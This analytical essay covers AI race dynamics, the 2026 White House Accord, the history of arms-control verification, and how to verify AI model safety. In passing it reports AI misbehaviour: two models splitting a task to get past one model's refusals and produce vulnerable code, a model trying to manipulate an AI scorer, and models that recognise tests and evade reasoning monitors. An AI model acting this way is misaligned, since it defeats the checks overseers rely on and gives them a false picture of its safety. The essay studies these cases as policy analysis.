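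A common speed limit could also benefit Anthropic commercially, because its revenue is well ahead of OpenAI's and a leader has more to gain than a challenger from rules that slow everyone. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of seeking regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make a limit useless, though, since a slowdown by the leading company is the most likely to slow others. By the end of November, OpenAI was also calling for shared capability limits, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

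### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

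The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a schedule it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
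| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord's commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues that the accord changes neither the companies' legal duties nor their commercial incentives. CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the committee's lawyers would reject a text in which companies merely "believe" that they "should" act. The signatories also use somewhat stronger wording, declaring that they "are committed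 to doing this" in the passage quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The December schedule answers part of the objection, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord also has an advantage over a promise by one company, because if all six competitors pay for audits, none falls behind the others by doing so. Outside auditors would add a check to an industry in which developers do much of their own safety testing. Amodei welcomes the accord as a move toward the evaluators he proposed.

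But the signatories have not agreed to limit how fast they improve their models, and Gan's model suggests that racing labs would turn part of any safety gain into more speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it, much as New York's drivers choose which garage tests their cars. Competition made those garages more lenient even though a state authority inspected them, and no such authority oversees AI auditors under the accord.

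## If every AI system did what its owner wanted, would the race end?

Suppose that researchers solve technical alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Suppose also that the solution adds no expense or delay, and that every developer uses it. This would remove a great deal of danger. In the 2013 race model, every team would choose full safety, because safety would no longer slow it down, and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. But the teams would still race, because each would prefer its own victory to a rival's.

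### Aligned with whom?

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition doesn't specify who "you" is. A company's managers, shareholders, customers and government may all want different things from the same system. Alignment research can make the system obey one of them, but it can't determine which one.

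*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls alignment a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperation is a "horizontal" problem among several parties whose wishes all count. Perfect alignment would give an owner and a machine the same interests, but two rival owners would be as opposed as before.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that an AI does good. A system aligned in that sense might refuse to help its owner dominate others, but a government that wanted dominance would choose a different system.

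A rival may find obedient AI more alarming than unreliable AI, because generals are more willing to depend on a weapon that won't turn on them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays with differing views on how dangerous this is. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. If they fear that a rival's AI will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces in a single strike, they may attack first, even if no AI could do it. James Fearon doubts that any AI could, because the defender can use decoys, act unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, while the attacker can't rehearse under real conditions. Even if he is right, leaders who don't accept his argument in a crisis may still attack first.

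### Two states with obedient systems

The two-country game from the opening section shows what alignment would and would not change. The winner gets 12 and the loser 2, and c is the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict if either country races. Suppose c is 5, and 4 of those points come from AI systems that escape their owners' control. Solving alignment then cuts c to 1. All development is now careful, but each country must still choose whether to hold back or to press ahead and use AI to gain power over its rival. If only one country holds back, it still has only a 0.2 chance of winning.

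The breakthrough therefore turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that hold back still get 7 each, but one that presses ahead alone now gets 9, and two that press ahead get 6 each. For states that were already racing, the payoff rises from 2 to 6.

If most of the danger comes from war and misuse instead, c falls much less. Mutual restraint can then remain an equilibrium, though each state must be more confident than before that the other will hold back.

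Obedient AI advisers don't get the states out of the prisoner's dilemma, because each system honestly recommends pressing ahead. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment can get them out. If the first state binds itself to hold back if and only if the second does, the second gets 7 if both hold back and 6 if both race, so it holds back.

This works only if the first state can see what the second is doing. Let q be the chance that the first state catches a violation in time to respond. The second state then expects a payoff of 9 − 3q from cheating, so it holds back only if q is above two thirds. False alarms raise this threshold. If the first state's system wrongly reports cheating 10 percent of the time, holding back is worth only 6.6 to the second state, and q must be above 80 percent.

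### How obedient systems can add up to disaster

Owners may also get an outcome none of them wants because their systems fail to reach a deal. Two sides that both prefer a bargain to a fight can still fail to reach one if each hides information or insists on a different fair way to divide the gains. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers how developers might prevent such failures, perhaps by agreeing to build a joint system. Training can contribute to the problem. Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI negotiator trained against too narrow a range of opponents may be badly overconfident when the stakes are high.

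Speed is a separate danger. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. No program had to disobey its owner for this to happen. A temporary halt in trading gave people time to react, but two armies with automated weapons may have no equivalent way to pause.

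Models that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers tried to produce vulnerable code by dividing the work between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer limits. The two models together succeeded 43 percent of the time, while each alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. A developer that tests only its own model would not detect this risk.

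*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could cause people to lose control of the economy. In the story told by Critch, an AI researcher, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. In one version, countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries loosen theirs. Eventually, industry uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch argues that if one company doesn't take a step, competition will push another to take it. Aligning or shutting down a particular system would therefore not be enough.

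Christiano objects that this story requires alignment to fail, because a system that uses up its shareholders' resources and lets them die is not doing what they want. Critch answers that company boards would tell their systems to stop asking for approval, because waiting for it made them slower than their rivals, and each board would wish that the others would stop too. Christiano considers a system that behaves well only while someone is checking to be a central example of misalignment.

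Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. Suppose one party reinvests 95 percent of its income while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. He estimates that the party's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about a third. Critch thinks small advantages add up because each is too small to make leaders meet and regulate it.

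If AI systems can be completely aligned without losing performance, Christiano has the stronger argument, because a system that understood its owners' wishes would rarely need to stop and ask. Critch's story is more convincing as a warning that competition could gradually undo alignment after researchers had achieved it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require any system to disobey. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work, taxes and military service. In the US, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, much as some states fund themselves with oil, and has less reason to give its citizens a say. Automated police and soldiers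 would also be less likely than human ones to refuse an order. International rivalry adds to the pressure to replace people, since a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

In this process, the owners of AI systems may get what they ask for while everyone else loses influence. Better alignment could speed it up, because an obedient AI system is a more attractive replacement for a human official. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient" and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

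Their argument is weaker on why people would let it happen. Citizens would still have votes when the change began, and they might have aligned advisers to warn them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Strikes or a political backlash might well interrupt that progress.

### Would aligned systems help their owners cooperate?

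Christiano replies more broadly that aligned systems would make these problems easier to solve. People with conflicting interests already sign contracts, share ownership of companies and elect representatives. AI systems could do the same on their owners' behalf, and could also help to negotiate and draft agreements. Others who share his view add that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers if their rivalry was likely to kill them. Only a handful of governments would need to agree, and they could slow down a good deal while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

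Some of this help may not require very advanced AI. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that near-term AI could work through the large amounts of information in a negotiation among many parties. A secure enough system could also act as a trusted intermediary, letting the parties use sensitive information without revealing it more widely.

In the two-state example, an adviser could look for a way to share the prize. If the winner gave the loser 4 points, they would get 8 and 6 instead of 12 and 2. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium again, and each state would need to be only 60 percent sure that the other would show restraint. Such a bargain can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without new technology, provided that the winner hands over the points.

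Experiments with AI agents have been less encouraging, though they used much weaker models than today's. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment that their industry polluted. Researchers tried 15 language models, and even the most advanced prevented a collapse only 54 percent of the time. A collapse hurts every agent, so the failures may reflect poor planning as much as selfishness, and stronger models could do better.

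In another 2024 study, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. A 2023 study of a simple negotiation game found that agents bargained more aggressively when they played repeatedly and criticized their own play.

These results show how the models behaved by default, and a government with a fully aligned system could tell it to be less aggressive. But the government would have to notice the problem and want to fix it. Newer models also differ widely, as the race game described earlier showed.

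### Timing, trust and commitment

AI help in settling disputes between great powers may come too late, because the systems best able to provide it may be the ones the powers are racing to build. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI, when states can't judge one another's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, partly because AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. But if she is right about when the danger is greatest, AGI advisers would arrive only after it had passed. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. On either view, modest help now could be more useful than much better help later, but current models lack the reliable alignment that the thought experiment assumes.

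Each side also has good reason to doubt the other's adviser, because an obedient system will bluff if its government would gain from it, and a more capable system will bluff better. Each government could listen only to its own adviser, but two honest advisers with different secret information may disagree about who is cheating or who would win a war. A neutral system would avoid this only if both sides trusted its builder or could check the system themselves, and checking it is a hard technical problem.

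A system that judges other systems is also a target for manipulation. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases when it expected another AI to do the scoring, and never when it expected a person. It was pursuing its assigned goal by a method nobody had requested. A state's AI system might try to manipulate a shared AI inspector in the same way.

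Governments may also trust their own systems too much. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Some researchers imagine leaders handing military decisions to loyal AI systems that are good at most things but bad at bargaining, and the systems' threats then starting a war. Skeptics reply that leaders would not give such systems irreversible control, and that an AI that powerful should foresee the risk. The 2003 case is a reason to doubt that being able to take back control is enough, because the operators could have intervened but did not.

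Even if everyone believes the advice, nobody is bound to follow it. If the winner in the example refuses to hand over the 4 points, no court can force it to, and it may by then be too strong for the loser to punish. Dafoe and colleagues explain that a party can make a promise credible by staking its reputation, handing the decision to a trusted third party, signing a contract, or using hardware and software that carry out the commitment automatically. Reputation matters little to a winner that expects never to need partners again, and no authority can enforce a contract between great powers. Automatic commitments are therefore attractive, and AI could allow them to follow much more complicated conditions.

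But a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It was meant to deter attacks, but once triggered, it would have left little chance to stop the launch. With AI, more states could make automatic threats, and two of them might rush to be the first to commit to demands that can't both be met.

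A person who can cancel the response protects against false alarms. However, as Hammond and colleagues note, a commitment may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. In the two-state example, suppose that the first state catches 90 percent of violations, and that the officials who stop every false alarm also block the response to 30 percent of the real violations it catches. The second state then faces a response to only 63 percent of its violations, just under the two thirds needed to deter it, so it cheats and the agreement fails.

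## When has arms-control verification worked, and when has it failed?

The agreement in the previous section's last example collapsed because too few violations drew a response. Closer inspection could catch more violations, but governments have often kept inspectors out, even when they had no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but an inspector who can search a military base for a banned weapon can also learn how to attack the base.

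### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two states. One could arm secretly, and the other could respond with war or an arms race. Both would be better off if the first state agreed not to arm in return for a more favorable settlement. But for the deal to hold, inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and they must not give the inspecting state so large a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and attack.

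Cheating doesn't pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that fails. S is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse, and G is what the cheater gains from being armed instead of punished. An attempt costs k, and δ slightly discounts later payoffs. The left side is the most that the cheater can expect to lose by forfeiting the deal, and the right side is its expected gain. (A successful attempt also ends the deal, because the state reveals its new weapon to gain leverage.)

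Suppose the stakes are worth 100 in total. A war now would give the inspecting state 60 and the other state 30, and would destroy the remaining 10. If the other state armed first, a war would give it 80. Each attempt costs 1, and δ is 0.99. Suppose also that inspections leak military secrets, so better detection shifts some of the value of a war from the inspected state to the inspecting one. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas.

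| Chance that an attempt succeeds | War value shifted by each 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection that is safe for the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 10% | 2 | 43% | 30% |
| 20% | 0 | 87% | 100% |
| 20% | 1 | Impossible | 10% |

If inspections leak no information, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspection would leave neither state militarily worse off than having no deal, and both would save the cost of arming and of responding to it. With larger leaks, inspections may have to catch 43 percent of attempts to cheat but become unsafe if they catch more than 30 percent, so no deal is possible. Faster technological progress makes a deal harder to reach. If attempts are twice as likely to succeed, even a small leak rules out a deal.

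Between the world wars, the great powers faced this trade-off. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers and aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit inspectors to its own bases because they would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it. A state can therefore refuse inspection to hide that it has too few weapons, so refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

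The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, and governments in each case also had other reasons to arm.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Nearly every weapon is dual-use, meaning it has a civilian counterpart that few people want to ban. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies on two properties.

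Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how its military and civilian versions develop, where states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to examine the technology more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets close inspection exposes.

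| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from 1970, spacecraft: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and many uses the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, and put five in the dead zone. Only one of the five, biotechnology, is covered by an arms-control treaty, and that treaty has no reliable way to detect cheating. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies knowing how the negotiations had turned out.

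The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964, the US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the US asked for inspections, which the Soviets rejected. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe credit the new designs and silos, citing a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence told the two kinds of rocket apart by their boosters and launch sites. Both probably mattered, since a silo helps only if a satellite can see it. The silos are the more useful precedent for AI because they show that governments can make a technology easier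 to verify by the way they deploy it. The superpowers did this by accident, since they built the silos to protect their missiles from attack.

By the 1970s, space weapons had become harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the US Space Shuttle as a weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing secrets.

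### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was a major success for on-site inspection. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, it was the first treaty under which the superpowers used extensive on-site inspections. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because the missiles were small and their launchers were mobile.

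In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the US proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive US factories. After talks resumed in 1985, negotiators settled on narrower access. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military power.

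Each side declared its missiles, and the other side's inspectors checked the inventory and watched the missiles being destroyed. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans destroyed 846. The US sent 129 teams to observe the Soviet eliminations, and in May 1991 American inspectors watched the Soviets blow up the last SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads.

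A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, posed a harder problem. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looked much like it. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that American inspectors stayed there permanently to check what left the plant. The US devised a sensor that could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another detector, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. These instruments reduced the trade-off because they identified the type of missile and revealed little else.

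The inspections did not find everything. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, banned Soviet missiles that the Soviet Union had not mentioned in the negotiations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, inspections ended on June 1, 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, though the ban continued. The US raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

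Even if inspections had continued, the permanent inspectors might well have missed the disputed weapon, because it was a cruise missile and they had watched a factory for ballistic missiles. American intelligence detected the weapon without the inspectors.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked what the government had declared and missed a secret weapons program. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In the 1980s, the agency compared Iraq's records with what its inspectors found on site to detect whether Iraq had diverted enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

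After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret effort by Iraq to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly, but they had gone only to the buildings that Iraq declared. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to search for an undeclared site. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used large electromagnets. Few people expected to find this method because the US had abandoned it as inefficient after using it during the Second World War.

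In the 1990s, IAEA inspectors began to swab surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium, and the agency made more use of satellite images and intelligence from its members. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a country declares more of its nuclear industry and gives inspectors wider access at short notice. But countries can decline the protocol, and Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in 2021.

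Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries tolerate intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

Iraq's government faced much greater risks from inspection after 1991. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The US was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programs. Because Saddam lived in those palaces and the same office protected him, proving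 that he had disarmed would have meant showing his enemies how to reach him.

American officials took Saddam Hussein's refusals as evidence of guilt, and the US invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off between transparency and security. That is probably too strong, because the US invaded even after inspectors returned in November 2002, entered some of the palaces and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

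### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons program behind Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US suspected a leak from the facility but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the program was after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

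The technology made the deception easier, because the same fermentation tanks can produce vaccines or weapons. A tiny sample can also grow into a new stockpile, so destroying a stockpile achieves much less than destroying a missile. Inspections might have uncovered an organization as large as Biopreparat, but later attempts to arrange them failed. In the 1990s, the US, Britain and Russia began visiting one another's biological sites, but the visits soon ended in disputes over access. In 2001, the US rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets, the two problems that define the dead zone.

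The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Its members declared more than 70,000 metric tons of chemical agents, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed in July 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. Inspectors had more trouble with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

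The convention allows challenge inspections in such cases. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory at short notice. The other member can't refuse, although three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request. The inspected country may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections for the same reason. Armed forces have few uses for toxic chemicals, but industry uses related ones everywhere.

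By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, though it evidently did not deter Syria. Governments also have reasons not to ask. A request may expose an intelligence source, it embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing, and it invites a request in return. Routine inspections avoid these problems because they don't involve an accusation.

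### When detection brings no response

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state responds as soon as it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) disputes this for the US, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honoring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty fits this description, since at least six years passed between the first American concerns and the US withdrawal.

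An agreement can also fail even when its verification still works. Russia suspended its part in monitoring New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026, although long-range missiles had not become any harder to count. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and expresses doubt that they are.

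Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that the uncertainty following a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network. Verification methods take years to develop, so it helps to have them ready when such an opening comes.

### Applying the record to AI

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and examining that code could reveal how other weapons or commercial products work. They reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" on these grounds in their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb), but they see this as a reason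 to build better verification equipment.

Katzke and Futerman agree that states are unlikely to control AI in general, but they are more hopeful about controlling a project to build superintelligence. They expect such a project to need the largest data centers, which are visible to satellites, and to play no part in the economy until it succeeds. A state could keep the chips that train the system separate from those that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn little about its armed forces. Katzke and Futerman also argue that states should be willing to let some secrets leak because a race would be so dangerous.

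Part of the disagreement is about what an agreement would limit. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman want to limit the most capable systems whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to make that distinction. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles instead of only military ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check but ruinous for the civilian economy. A limit on the largest AI training runs would also do some economic harm, though far less than a ban on all AI.

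Pacing may be easier to verify than a ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power less. The same would be true of AI if training slightly beyond the limit brought only a slight advantage. But if a small lead allowed a developer's AI to improve itself much faster, developers would be far more tempted to cheat, and a pacing agreement would need nearly perfect detection.

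Vaynman and Volpe's historical evidence also applies imperfectly to AI. They excluded technologies that serve only as components or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them together. They describe AI as mainly a technology that improves others. But if AI carries a risk of catastrophe, states have much more to gain from limiting it than they had from limiting electricity.

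Several facts about AI in 2026 support Katzke and Futerman. Cankaya and colleagues design their equipment for sites with around 100,000 AI chips or more, which are hard to hide. Few companies operate at this scale. The largest training runs are also separate enough that a company can stop one and continue its other work, as OpenAI did in August.

Other facts favor Vaynman and Volpe. The companies most likely to build superintelligence already earn billions of dollars a quarter from earlier versions of their models, so the work is part of the economy long before it succeeds. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI companies have also formed partnerships with arms manufacturers. The chips that serve customers can also be used for research, and reinforcement learning involves running a model repeatedly, much as customers do. When OpenAI paused its training, outsiders struggled to tell whether safety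 was the real reason. Katzke and Futerman concede that their case would weaken if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed much less computing power.

AI also changes faster than past weapons did. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. An agreement that names particular models or methods could be out of date when it takes effect, so it would need a way to revise its limits.

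Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could make military AI easier to recognize, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it technical markers. Missile silos are a precedent. Markers could help enforce limits on AI weapons, but they would be of little use against a civilian company secretly training a superintelligence, because its systems would carry no military marker.

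On balance, Katzke and Futerman are right that the largest data centers are hard to hide, and Vaynman and Volpe are right that it is hard to tell what happens inside them. A US official described the same difficulty with nuclear plants in 1967, observing that intelligence could often locate them but that usually only inspection could establish what went on there. States accepted nuclear inspections because the plants contained few unrelated secrets. An AI data center may hold customers' data, a company's most valuable models and military work, so inspectors would need a counterpart to the sensor at Votkinsk, one that could show whether the chips were being used within the agreed limits while revealing almost nothing else.

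## Can a developer prove to a rival that its model is safe?

The inspectors at Votkinsk only had to establish which type of missile was leaving the factory. A government worried about a rival's AI model may want to know whether the developer followed the safety procedure it described, whether the model passed a particular test, or whether the model is safe. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and developers can't yet establish the last even for their own models.

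### Procedures, tests and safety

A claim about procedure is a claim about what the developer did. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must go through an alignment evaluation that can block their use inside the company. Such an evaluation leaves records and logs, and employees know whether it happened, so a developer would struggle to fake all the evidence. But the developer could follow its procedure exactly and still miss problems because the procedure was too weak.

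To believe a test result, an outsider must know that the developer tested the same model it uses and did not report only the best of several attempts. The outsider must also know whether the model met similar problems in training, because a model that did may have learned to pass the test without learning to behave well elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI revised it to clarify this point. The revision specified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training and how one of them, a staged temptation to misbehave, related to the training.

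OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes how the two rivals each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released. Unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous, are harder to test this way because the developer would have to give a competitor access to them.

A claim that a model is safe concerns everything it will do, including in situations that nobody thought to test. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tests without one dangerous act. If the tests resemble real use, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of dangerous acts is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still act dangerously almost 300 times a day. If real use differs from the tests, that limit doesn't hold. OpenAI similarly warned in its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish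 reliability across settings.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI verification with nuclear arms control, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behavior before it happens.

A treaty does not have to wait for proof that a model is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a party has kept a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. For instance, states might agree that a developer can release a model widely only if the model scores below a set level on a test of how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could confirm the score without settling whether the level is low enough. Similarly, inspectors under the INF Treaty confirmed that the missiles were gone and left governments to judge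 whether Europe was safer. But if governments choose a bad rule, a catastrophe can still follow even if everyone complies.

### Models that recognize a test

Testers can miss a dangerous behavior because it is rare, because it appears only in situations they did not test, or because the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. The last problem is growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

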